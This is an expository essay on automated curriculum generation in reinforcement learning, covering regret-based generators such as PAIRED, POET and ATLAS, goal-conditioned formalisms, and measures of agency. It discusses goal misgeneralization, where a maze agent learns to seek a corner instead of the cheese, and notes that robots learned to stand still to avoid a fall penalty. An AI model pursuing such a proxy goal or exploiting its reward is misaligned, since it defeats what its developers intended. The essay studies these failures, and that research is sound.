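# Does Choosing a Learner's Training Problems Set Its Goals?

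## What are the generator and the learner, and what could "setting goals" mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a number, called a reward, that depends on what happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Because nobody tells the program which action was right, it needs many problems to practise on, and someone or something has to choose them.

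In many training systems, software chooses the learner's problems. These systems have a generator, which selects or invents the problems, and a learner, which attempts them and changes as a result. Some papers call these the teacher and the student. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), for example, describes a student that learns alongside two teachers, one that designs new problems and one that picks old ones to try again. Both teachers are generators in the sense used here.

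A teacher who sets exercises influences what a student becomes good at, but it is less clear whether the choice of exercises also determines what the student will try to achieve. The difference matters for safety. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas one that lacks skill risks only accidents.

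### The training loop

A simulated mouse in a maze is enough to show all the parts. The maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Some cells hold walls, one holds the mouse and one holds a piece of cheese. At each step the mouse can try to move up, down, left or right, but it can't move through walls or off the grid. The attempt ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no reward for anything else.

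In each round of training, the generator draws a maze, setting which cells are walls, where the mouse starts and where the cheese lies. The learner, a neural network that controls the mouse, receives a picture of the maze and picks a move, then repeats this with the updated picture until the attempt ends. The success test scores the attempt, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the network. The generator then draws the next maze, which may depend on how the learner did on earlier ones.

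In practice, many attempts run in parallel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues run 256 mazes at once for 128 steps each before they adjust the network, so their 200 million training steps make up about 6,100 rounds. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same cycle in general terms. Training starts with a random policy, then repeatedly generates environments that suit the policy's continued learning and trains it on them, until the policy settles or the computing budget runs out.

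A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. The mouse's policy is the network's mapping from a picture of the maze to a probability for each of the four moves. A *level* is one fully specified problem, so two mazes that differ by a single wall are two levels. A *curriculum* is the sequence or changing mixture of levels on which the learner trains. The *reward function* is the success test in mathematical form. It assigns a number to each step based on the situation before the move, the move, and the situation after it.

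The learner receives only the rewards for the steps it takes, as Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. It never receives the reward function. For example, a mouse that has never touched the cheese has no evidence that touching it gives a reward.

A developer sets the generator's limits by writing an environment with blanks for the generator to fill in, such as a grid on which the walls, the mouse and the cheese have no positions yet. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) likens this sort of environment to a level editor. In the cheese maze, the blanks are all positions, so the generator cannot change the rule that cheese earns a reward of 1. In the paper's more general formulation, the blanks can also include how the world responds to actions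 and what earns reward.

### Why let software choose the problems?

Suppose a developer wants to train a robot in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can lie in many arrangements, some stacked on others, and the developer may not know which arrangements are typical. Dennis and colleagues use this example to argue that listing the relevant situations by hand may be impractical or even impossible, and that it takes a lot of time even for someone who knows them all. The number of situations needed is also a problem. The mouse trains on 256 new mazes each round, about 1.6 million in total, which is far more than anyone would draw by hand.

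Drawing levels at random, which researchers call domain randomization, can supply as many levels as training needs, but it takes no account of what the learner can already do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make each cell a wall with a probability of 25%, independently of the others, which gives about 42 walls on an average grid. If the cheese can also land anywhere, it sometimes lands next to the mouse, and a practised learner gains nothing from such a maze. In other mazes, walls block every path to the cheese. Corridors and rooms are also rare, because walls placed independently seldom line up.

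Picking the hardest levels doesn't solve the problem, because the hardest maze is one with no route to the cheese. Dennis and colleagues observe that a generator trained only to lower the learner's score is rewarded for building such mazes.

### Regret

A more useful measure would be high for levels that the learner fails but could have solved. Regret, a notion from decision theory, has this property. It is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the score the learner gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write it as

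$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

where θ is the level, π is the learner's policy and R is the reward function. V is the return, meaning the total reward that a policy earns on that level on average, with later rewards counting for less. The maximum runs over all possible policies π′. Regret is zero when the learner does as well as any policy could, and it is never negative.

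Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues set at 0.999. A mouse that reaches the cheese on its *d*-th move therefore earns γ^(d−1), and its return is highest when *d* is the length of the shortest open path.

For example, a mouse might start at the centre of a maze, with the cheese six cells away at the right-hand edge of the same row. Walls block the direct way, so the shortest open path takes ten moves and the best achievable return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.991. If the learner reaches the cheese only on its fortieth move, it earns 0.999³⁹, or about 0.962, and its regret is 0.991 − 0.962 = 0.029.

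| What happens | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse takes the ten-move path | 0.991 | 0 |
| The mouse arrives on move 40 | 0.962 | 0.029 |
| The mouse takes the ten-move path in half its attempts and never arrives in the rest | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| The mouse never arrives | 0 | 0.991 |
| Walls seal off the cheese, so no mouse could arrive | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor so close to 1, taking longer lowers the return very little, so nearly all of the regret comes from failing to reach the goal. Much of the measure's appeal comes from the case in the bottom row. On an impossible maze, the learner's return and the best achievable return are both zero, so regret is zero. A generator that maximizes regret therefore gains nothing by producing impossible mazes, or mazes that the learner has already mastered.

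Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable score. A shortest-path algorithm can find it for a small maze, but nobody knows it for most problems, so generators use estimates, such as a second learner's score on the same problem.

Regret also depends on the reward function, which is why R appears in the formula. Suppose the mouse in the example takes the shortest route to the top-left corner of the grid and stays there. Its regret is 0.991 under the reward for cheese, but zero under a reward function that gives 1 for the first visit to the corner.

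### Three meanings of "goal"

Whether the mouse in the corner failed to reach its goal or reached a goal that nobody intended depends on what "goal" means. Colas and colleagues start from the psychological definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism commits itself to approach or avoid. In a person, having a target in mind, pursuing it and recognising success usually go together, but a training system can divide them among separate parts.

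The *success test* is the rule that scores attempts during training. In the maze, it is the reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. Researchers in reinforcement learning often call this the goal, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues define "reward function" and "goal" as synonyms. The success test is part of the training set-up, not the learner, so a developer can delete it after training without changing how the mouse moves.

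A *stated goal* is a goal that the learner receives as part of its input. The cheese mouse has none. Its input is three layers showing the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and nothing in them marks the cheese as something to reach. Adding a pair of coordinates to the input, and rewarding the mouse for reaching them, would give it a stated goal and make the network a goal-conditioned policy. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes such a policy, which takes the goal as an input, and a separate function that checks whether the current state satisfies the goal.

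Colas and colleagues include both elements in their formal definition. A goal is a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact representation, such as target coordinates in a maze, and *R* is a function that measures progress towards the target. Developers normally make sure that the two match, but the mathematics doesn't require it. A programming mistake might give the mouse the coordinates of random cells while *R* still rewarded it for reaching the cheese. Training would then favour a policy that ignores the coordinates.

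A *learned goal* is what a trained learner acts to achieve in situations unlike its training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the policy appears to optimize once circumstances change. They illustrate the distinction with a maze, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues later adapted. Suppose the generator puts the cheese in the top-left corner of every training maze. A policy that seeks the cheese and a policy that seeks the corner then take the same shortest path and earn the same score, so the reward cannot distinguish them, however many such mazes the generator produces. If the cheese is at the right-hand edge after training and the mouse still goes efficiently to the empty corner, its learned goal is the corner, although the success test never rewarded reaching the corner itself.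 Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

An observer can read a reward function in the code but has to infer a learned goal from behaviour, and the inference can be wrong. The observer can learn little about a goal from unskilled behaviour, such as a mouse repeatedly bumping into walls. Even the same walk can fit more than one description, such as "go to the corner" and "go as far up and to the left as the walls allow". A learner can also have more than one learned goal. The trained mouse in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) heads for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

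If the programming mistake and the fixed corner are combined, the three meanings can each give a different goal in a single attempt. The coordinates specify a cell at the bottom of the grid, the success test rewards reaching cheese at the right-hand edge, and the mouse walks to the top left.

### What there is to ask about the generator

"Setting a learner's goals" could therefore mean writing its success test, giving it a stated goal, or causing it to acquire a learned goal. A generator might do one of these without the others. In the cheese maze, it sets positions but doesn't change the reward rule. Colas and colleagues use "task" for a complete problem, including both its world and its reward function, and warn against confusing a task with a goal. A generator that only moves walls produces new tasks under the same reward function, while one that picks target coordinates also changes what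 earns reward. Even a generator that only moves walls determines which behaviours the success test can distinguish.

One could attribute a goal to the learner, the generator, the training algorithm or the loop as a whole, or only to the developer who wrote the success test. The learner is the obvious candidate because it moves the mouse. But a generator that searches for mazes with high regret also selects its outputs by their effects, and the training algorithm pushes a score upwards each round.

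The generator and the learner need not be separate programs. Colas and colleagues use the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. They add that a developer can often turn a system with externally supplied goals into an autotelic one by moving the goal-generating process inside the agent. This can mean only redrawing the agent's boundary to include a component that already existed. Does a system that writes its own problems direct itself, or does it still indirectly follow a rule that its developers wrote for choosing problems?

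## Does picking a problem also pick what counts as success?

The generator in the cheese maze sets positions but doesn't change the reward rule. Generators in other systems can vary more, including, in one case, the reward rule itself. These systems look very different, but only part of that difference is real. The rest comes from how researchers choose to write down a training problem.

### What generators may vary

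Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged robots to cross obstacle courses. Their generator makes small random changes to existing courses. It can alter the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. Every course pays by the same formula. A robot that falls gets −100, and at any other step it earns

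$$130 \times \Delta x - 5 \times \Delta\text{hull angle} - 0.00035 \times \text{torque}$$

where Δx is the distance it moves forward. The other two terms charge it for tilting its body and for using its motors. Wang and colleagues also decided that a robot has solved a course when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. The generator can't touch either rule, although the terrain affects which behaviours pay. On a course with wide gaps, robots that trained there from scratch learned to stop at the edge of the first gap, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

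Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED system has a generator that builds mazes one object at a time, placing first the learner, then the target, then the obstacles. The reward for reaching the target stays the same, but the rewarded cell differs from maze to maze. In another experiment, the generator instead applies extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every time step.

A generator can also pick a target and pass it to the learner. *Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Raileanu and colleagues, 2021) describes AMIGo, a system in which the generator picks a grid cell and passes its coordinates to the learner through an extra input layer. The learner gets a reward of 1 when the content of that cell differs from what it was at the start of the attempt. It can change the content by moving onto the cell, picking up a key from it, opening a door in it or dropping an object on it. This reward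 is added to any reward for the environment's own task.

A target can also be a colour. In *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) put a learner in a simulated room full of coloured objects. The generator, which they call the setter, picks a colour. The learner receives that colour as input and gets a reward of 1 if a patch at the centre of its view matches it closely enough. If the target is green but nothing in the room is, the learner can carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the point between them.

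In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model writes short Python programs and then answers questions about them. In one kind of task, the model proposes a program and an input, then has to predict the output. The model chooses the problem, but the correct answer comes from running the program in Python. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which reuses the system's code, likewise describes the model as proposing a task and the environment as validating it and supplying the reference solution.

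In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2026) let the generator vary the reward rule along with the level. To their knowledge, earlier research on automatic environment design had only generated levels for a fixed task. Their system, ATLAS, expresses each task as a *reward machine*, a small flow chart that tracks progress and gives a reward at certain transitions. For the task "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine has three states. It moves from the first state to the second when the learner faces a ball, then to the final state, with a reward of 1, when the learner faces a red square. The generator can swap one condition for another and add or remove states.

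A task may be impossible in the level it is paired with, for example if it requires a red door and the level has no doors. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Restricting each task to objects present in its level raised the share to 83.4%.

| System | What the generator varies | What earns reward | Who wrote the success test |
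|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Terrain | Moving forward without falling | The researchers, as one formula for all terrain |
| PAIRED (mazes) | Walls, starting cell, target cell | Reaching the target | The researchers wrote the rule, and the generator places the target |
| AMIGo | Target cell | Changing what the target cell contains | The researchers wrote the check, and the generator fills in the cell |
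| Setter-solver | Target colour or object | Producing something similar to the target | The researchers wrote the similarity check, and the generator fills in the target |
| Absolute Zero | Program and input | Giving an answer that passes a check in Python | The researchers wrote the check, and the model writes the program that the check runs |
| ATLAS | Level and reward machine | Completing the machine's steps | The researchers wrote the list of possible conditions, and the generator combines them into a rule |

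### Where the generator's choice enters the mathematics

Researchers have two standard ways to describe such systems. Dennis and colleagues use an *underspecified partially observable Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Partially observable" means that the learner's input can leave out part of the state, and "underspecified" means that the developer has left blanks for the generator. The full definition is

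$$\mathcal{M} = \langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$$

where *A* is the set of actions, *O* the set of observations, *S* the set of states and γ the discount factor. The function 𝓘 turns a state into what the learner observes. Θ contains the possible ways to fill in the blanks. The generator's choice θ enters through the transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state, while the reward depends on the state alone:

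$$\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S), \qquad \mathcal{R}: S \to \mathbb{R}$$

The alternative is a *goal-conditioned* problem. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, define an ordinary reinforcement learning problem as a tuple ⟨*O*, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩, in which the reward depends on the history of observations and actions so far. They then add a set of goals *G* and make the goal an argument of the reward function:

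$$T: H \to \Delta(O), \qquad R: H \times G \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here *H* is the set of possible histories. The goal affects what earns reward but not the dynamics. It is also an input to the policy.

Whether a generator chooses worlds or goals depends on what the developer counts as part of the state. In the systems' own formalisms, PAIRED's generator seems to choose worlds, since θ enters the dynamics, and AMIGo's seems to choose goals, since *g* enters the reward.

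### One rule for nine targets

In a three-by-three grid with no walls, the learner starts in the corner cell (1,1) and can move up, down, left or right. The generator picks a target cell.

In the goal-conditioned version, the state is the learner's position *p*, so there are nine states. The reward *R*(*p*, *g*) is 1 if *p* = *g* and 0 otherwise. When the generator moves the target from (3,3) to (3,1), it replaces one reward function on those nine states with another, and so chooses a goal.

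We can now include the target's coordinates in the state, so that each of the 81 states is a pair (*p*, *g*) of the learner's position and the target's. The learner's moves change only *p*. The reward is 1 whenever *p* = *g*, which happens in nine states, and this reward function never changes. Dennis and colleagues' formalism requires the generator's choice, θ, to enter through the dynamics, so the environment copies θ into *g* before the learner's first move. A generator that moves the target therefore chooses a different environment with the same reward function.

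If the learner receives the same input in both versions, no experiment on the trained learner could show which version its developer wrote down. Suppose the target is (3,3) and the discount factor is 0.9. The shortest path takes four moves and earns 0.9³, or 0.729, in both versions. Every policy also takes the same paths with the same probabilities and earns the same rewards, so regret is the same on every level and the training algorithm makes the same adjustments.

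AMIGo can be converted in the same way, but its state must store the cell's original contents as well as its coordinates, because the success test checks whether the cell has changed. PAIRED can be converted in the opposite direction. If we take the target's position out of the state and treat it as *g*, PAIRED's generator picks a new reward function for every maze. PAIRED's reward is therefore fixed only in the notation that Dennis and colleagues chose.

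POET doesn't convert in this way. You can compute its reward for a step from the robot's movement, without knowing the shape of the terrain, so a goal-conditioned version would have a set *G* with only one member. In the grid, by contrast, computing the reward requires knowing the target as well as the learner's position. Systems can therefore differ in whether the reward depends on something the generator wrote, and re-encoding them doesn't remove that difference.

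### Can the learner observe the target?

The conversion also required the learner's input to stay the same. If the developer removes the target's coordinates from the input, the success test is still "position equals target", but the best policy is very different.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of the eight cells other than the start. A learner that receives the coordinates can take the shortest path. Two of the cells are one move away, three are two moves away, two are three moves away and one is four moves away, for an average of 2.25 moves. A learner without the coordinates has to search. Its best option is a path that enters a new cell on every move, which takes 4.5 moves on average to reach the target. It follows this path whichever target the generator picked. The generator has still decided which cell earns reward, but it has not given this learner a stated goal.

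Systems differ in whether the learner receives its goal as input, and the choice of formalism can hide this difference. PAIRED's learner receives only the part of the maze near it, so it has to explore to find the target, and Dennis and colleagues give it a network with memory for this purpose. The learners in AMIGo and the setter-solver system receive the target directly. ATLAS is a mixture, because its learner receives the reward machine and the machine's current state, but only a five-by-five patch of the level in front of it. Its stated goal can therefore be "face a red square" before any red square has appeared in its input.

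Seeing a specification is also different from seeing the success test. In one of Absolute Zero's task types, the model must reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It receives half of the examples and a message about the program, and its answer has to work on the other half. The model wrote the message itself when acting as generator, and Zhao and colleagues don't constrain its contents. The message could describe a program that reverses a list as one that sorts it. A learner that followed that message would fail, because the hidden examples still determine the score. Here the generator controls part of the stated goal but can't make the success test match it.

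### How much can one rule leave open?

Any collection of reward functions can be combined into a single reward rule for all levels. If we number the functions and write a number *k* into the state, the rule "apply reward function number *k*" covers every level and never changes. Requiring a single rule therefore limits what the generator can count as success only to the functions in the collection.

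On the nine-cell grid, a success test that depends only on the learner's position must count at least one cell as a success, which leaves 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible tests. Under the rule "position equals target", the generator can choose only nine of them, one for each cell.

Suppose the developer replaces the target's coordinates with a list of nine digits, a 0 or 1 for each cell, and changes the rule to "the current cell's digit is 1". This rule is as short and constant as the old one, but it lets the generator produce all 511 tests, including "any cell in the top row" and "anywhere except the centre". The developer still writes the rule, but the generator alone now determines which cells count.

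AMIGo resembles the grid with coordinates, because its generator can only set goals that change one cell. ATLAS lets its generator choose from a much wider range of tasks, built from conditions about facing an object, carrying one, or having two objects next to each other. Balls, squares and keys can have any of six colours or an unspecified colour, and doors can also be open, closed, locked or in an unspecified state. That makes 49 conditions about facing something. A chain of five such conditions, the longest that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use in their main experiments, allows 49⁵ tasks, or about 282 million, before counting any that involve carrying or placing objects. Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, but the researchers did decide that every task would be built from these kinds of conditions.

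Another of Absolute Zero's task types comes close to the list of digits. The model receives a program and an output and has to find an input that produces that output. Several inputs may work, so Python runs the program on the model's answer and checks whether the output matches. The program, which the model wrote as generator, determines which answers pass. Zhao and colleagues started the system with a program that returns its input unchanged, for which only one input is correct. If the model wrote a program that returned 0 for everything, every valid input would be correct. The researchers' rule of running the program and comparing outputs would be the same for both programs.

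### Does it matter who wrote the test?

One could conclude that choosing a problem and choosing a goal differ only in notation. The grid example supports this, since the same system can have nine reward functions or one. Sigaud and colleagues' definition of a goal-conditioned problem also supports it, because they deliberately leave open whether goals come from the environment, another agent or the learner itself. Two learners that receive the same inputs and rewards will learn the same things, whoever wrote the reward rule.

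The opposing view is that authorship matters because a person who writes a success test can examine it before training and decide what it will never reward. A developer who doesn't want to reward the learner for reaching the centre of the grid can delete one target from a list of nine. With the nine-digit list, the developer has to notice that the generator could mark the centre and then hold that digit at 0. Programs are harder to inspect. Zhao and colleagues require every program to give the same output each time it runs on the same input, but they run it only twice to check this, to limit computation. A program that gave a different output once in a thousand runs would nearly always pass.

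Some researchers want to have generators define more of what counts as success. Wang and colleagues argue that an open-ended process needs environments that change, ultimately including the reward function, because no amount of training on a fixed task such as Go will produce a system that can write poetry. Sigaud and colleagues point out a practical problem with an earlier definition of open-ended learning, in which every task has an externally defined reward function. Designers can't supply reward functions in advance for tasks they can't anticipate. On this account, a generator that keeps producing unforeseen tasks needs some other source of success tests.

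The notational view is right that the presence of *g* in a formula doesn't settle the question. But it shows only that two descriptions of one system can be equivalent, not that different systems are. A generator that can produce nine success tests differs from one that can produce 511, whatever notation is used. It is more informative to compare the ranges of tests that generators can produce, and the people or processes that set those ranges.

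Sigaud and colleagues similarly distinguish problems whose goals all come from one goal space from problems in which a process also keeps generating new goal spaces. ATLAS has millions of tasks, all within a single goal space. Its generator can require a ball, then a key, then an open blue door, but it can't require the learner to move quietly, because the researchers' list of conditions includes nothing about noise.

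## Where in the training loop does goal-directedness lie?

Two generators can produce the same range of levels but choose among them differently. For example, one may draw mazes at random while the other searches for mazes that the learner fails. The second generator seems to pursue a goal, so it might be an agent too. Researchers have proposed formal tests for agency and goal-directedness, and their results depend on where one draws the boundary around the system and on whether training is still going on.

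### Four ways to choose the next level

The simplest generator is a random sampler, which draws every level from fixed probabilities, as in domain randomization. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, a rule for decisions under ignorance that treats every possibility as equally likely.

POET keeps a population of obstacle courses and walking robots. It makes random changes to the courses, tests the robots on the new versions, and discards some of them using a reward threshold that, as Dennis and colleagues point out, the researchers chose by hand. With a minimum score of 50, for example, POET would keep a new course with a slightly wider gap if a robot scored 80 on it, but discard it if every robot fell and scored below zero. The robots train on the surviving courses, which POET then changes further. POET can also move a robot to another course if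 it does better there, an idea that Uber, whose laboratory developed POET, credits to an earlier algorithm, the Innovation Engine. The robots' performance affects the selection of courses only when POET decides which to discard, because the random changes don't depend on it.

A replay generator stores useful levels and reuses them. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Prioritised Level Replay. It draws random levels, runs the learner on each, and scores each level with an estimate of regret. It keeps high-scoring levels in a buffer. The learner then trains on levels sampled from the buffer, with preference given to those that have high scores or haven't been used recently. One common score is the highest return the learner has earned on a level minus the return its network currently predicts, averaged over the attempt. If the learner's highest return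 on a maze is 0.95 and its network now predicts 0.40 throughout, the score is 0.55. A related system, ACCEL, also makes random changes to high-scoring levels, which combines replay with POET's kind of mutation.

PAIRED uses a neural network as its generator and trains it by reinforcement learning. Dennis and colleagues call this network the adversary. They call the learner the protagonist, and add a second learner, the antagonist, whose only purpose is to help estimate regret. In each round, the adversary builds a maze and both learners attempt it several times. The program then computes

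$$\text{regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U(\tau^P)\right]$$

where τ^A and τ^P are attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist, and *U* is the return from an attempt. The formula compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If these are 0.95 and 0.30, the adversary and the antagonist each receive a reward of 0.65, and the protagonist receives −0.65. The training algorithm then makes the adversary more likely to repeat the placements that led to this maze. As with exact regret, an impossible maze earns the adversary nothing. If quicker solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist finishes an easy maze sooner.

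While the adversary builds a maze, its input consists of the maze so far, the current step number and some random numbers, with no information about either learner. It can adapt to the protagonist's progress only because training keeps changing the adversary's network.

### Would the generator adapt if its levels had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can reduce the flow of water as well as any plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

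The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If an experimenter lowers that 90% to 10% and the mouse has a chance to find out, it starts going left, which makes it an agent under this definition. The experimenter has to change the rule for where the cheese appears, not just move the cheese once, because a single surprise gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

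Whether adaptation through retraining counts as agency depends on what the system includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat attached to a heater that someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They likewise consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally isn't one, because its network no longer changes.

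To apply this to generators, suppose a developer changes the maze simulator so that learners can walk through walls in the left half of the grid. Walls there no longer make a maze harder.

The random sampler still places about half of its walls where they have no effect, so it is not an agent. A replay generator reruns the learner on its levels, now gives low scores to mazes with most of their walls on the left, and fills its buffer with others. In PAIRED, those mazes stop producing regret, so training shifts the adversary towards building on the right. If the developer had frozen the adversary's network before changing the simulator, the adversary would have kept building on the left. The agent in PAIRED is therefore the adversary together with its training algorithm. The replay generator is an agent by itself because it already includes the program that updates its scores.

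POET is harder to classify. If weaker gravity let the robots clear wider gaps, more courses with wide gaps would pass the threshold, so POET would adapt. But Kenton and colleagues also require the adaptation to occur because of what the choice brings about. An agent should therefore not respond to a change in an outcome that its choice can't affect. Suppose every course gave a score of 10, whatever its terrain, and a developer then raised this to 100. No choice of course could improve the score in either case, and a generator that ranked courses by score would rank them the same way. POET with a threshold of 50 would go from discarding every new course to keeping all of them. This is more like a thermostat reacting to a reading than like choosing courses for their effects.

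Dennis and colleagues describe POET as using a population of adversaries that lower the learner's score. For their own experiments, they approximated it by sampling the adversary and the learner from two populations and rewarding each adversary with the negative of the learner's score. This made their generator more agent-like than a system that makes random changes and applies a threshold.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their procedure labels a variable as a decision also depends on how one models the system. If a model includes the finished maze but leaves out the adversary's placements, the procedure labels the maze itself as the decision.

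### How well does a goal predict the generator's choices?

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness on a continuous scale. They draw on a different part of Dennett's account, which holds that attributing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. They represent a candidate goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and measure how much better than chance one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues that goal.

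The assumption alone doesn't give a prediction, because a system might pursue a goal well or badly. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. They then use whichever of these policies best matches the actual behaviour:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

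MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, π is the system's actual policy, and *D* is one of its decisions. Pa_D is the information available when the system makes the decision, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a uniform guess would predict it. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats. It can't be negative, and for a single decision it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of options.

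Suppose a generator can choose any of four levels, A, B, C or D, and the learner is equally likely to be in any of four states of skill. In each state, a different level has a regret of 1 and the other three have a regret of 0. The utility function is regret.

A maximally random policy with a given average regret puts some probability on the highest-regret level and splits the rest equally among the other three. If the generator picks the highest-regret level a fraction *h* of the time, the best prediction also gives it a probability of *h*. The score is then

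$$\text{MEG} = \ln 4 + h \ln h + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{3}$$

For a generator that picks the highest-regret level 97% of the time, this is 1.386 − 0.030 − 0.138, or about 1.22 nats.

| Generator | How often it picks the highest-regret level | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Picks uniformly at random | 25% | 0 |
| Always picks level A | 25% | 0 |
| Discards two of the lower-regret levels, then picks at random | 50% | 0.14 |
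| Picks the highest-regret level with occasional errors | 97% | 1.22 |
| Always picks the highest-regret level | 100% | 1.39 |
| Never picks the highest-regret level | 0% | 0.29 |

A generator that always picks level A is completely predictable, but regret doesn't help predict it. PAIRED's adversary behaves like this once its network is frozen. It gets no information about the learner, so it can't adapt its mazes to the learner's state, even if it once built the best possible maze for one state. While training continues and works well, the adversary and its training algorithm together can behave much like the generator with occasional errors. By both tests, therefore, PAIRED's pursuit of regret belongs to the combination of adversary and training algorithm.

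A generator like POET, which removes some unsuitable levels and then chooses blindly, gets a low but positive score in this example. The score in the bottom row is 0.29 because consistently avoiding high regret is also unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues count this avoidance as goal-directed, although they explain how to give it a negative score instead.

The score depends heavily on the choice of utility function. If the utility were 1 for picking level A and 0 otherwise, a generator that always picks A would score 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions. The score also depends on the situations in which one tests the system. If the learner were in the state that makes A the best choice 70% of the time, always picking A would score 0.45 for regret, even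 though the generator would be the same.

Regret may be the wrong utility function for replay generators. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels from a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the robot always failed to those it always solved. They compared the two most common estimates of regret with how often the robot succeeded. Overall, the estimates followed success rate rather than regret, so replay generators often chose levels the learner had already mastered. They suspect this happens because the learner's network predicts returns poorly when the learner observes only a small part of its surroundings.

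Suppose a replay generator always picks the level with the highest estimated regret, but that level has the highest actual regret only 40% of the time. In the four-level example, the generator would score 1.39 with estimated regret as the utility function, but only 0.05 with actual regret. It would pursue estimated regret perfectly and actual regret hardly at all. A developer who said it maximizes regret would be describing what it was meant to do.

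Rutherford and colleagues kept much the same process for scoring and storing levels but changed what it selected for. They replaced the estimate with a simpler score, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The score is highest for levels that the learner solves half the time. Their generator runs the learner on thousands of random levels and keeps the ones with the highest scores. In four simulated domains, it outperformed random sampling and the replay generators they tested.

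Scores for different generators are hard to compare, because larger problems give more chances to show evidence of a goal. A generator that places ten objects anywhere on a 13-by-13 grid could score up to 10 × ln 169, or about 51 nats, compared with 1.39 nats for one that chooses among four levels. Easy goals also lower the score. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 for the reward it was maximizing when the target was one square, but 18.9 when the target extended four squares along each of two edges. Many policies do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for it.

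### What happens to the learner when training stops?

The two tests often disagree about the learner. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once its network stops changing. But MacDermott and colleagues can give such a policy a high score, because their score doesn't depend on whether the policy can still learn. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one step. It scores 0.19 nats if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

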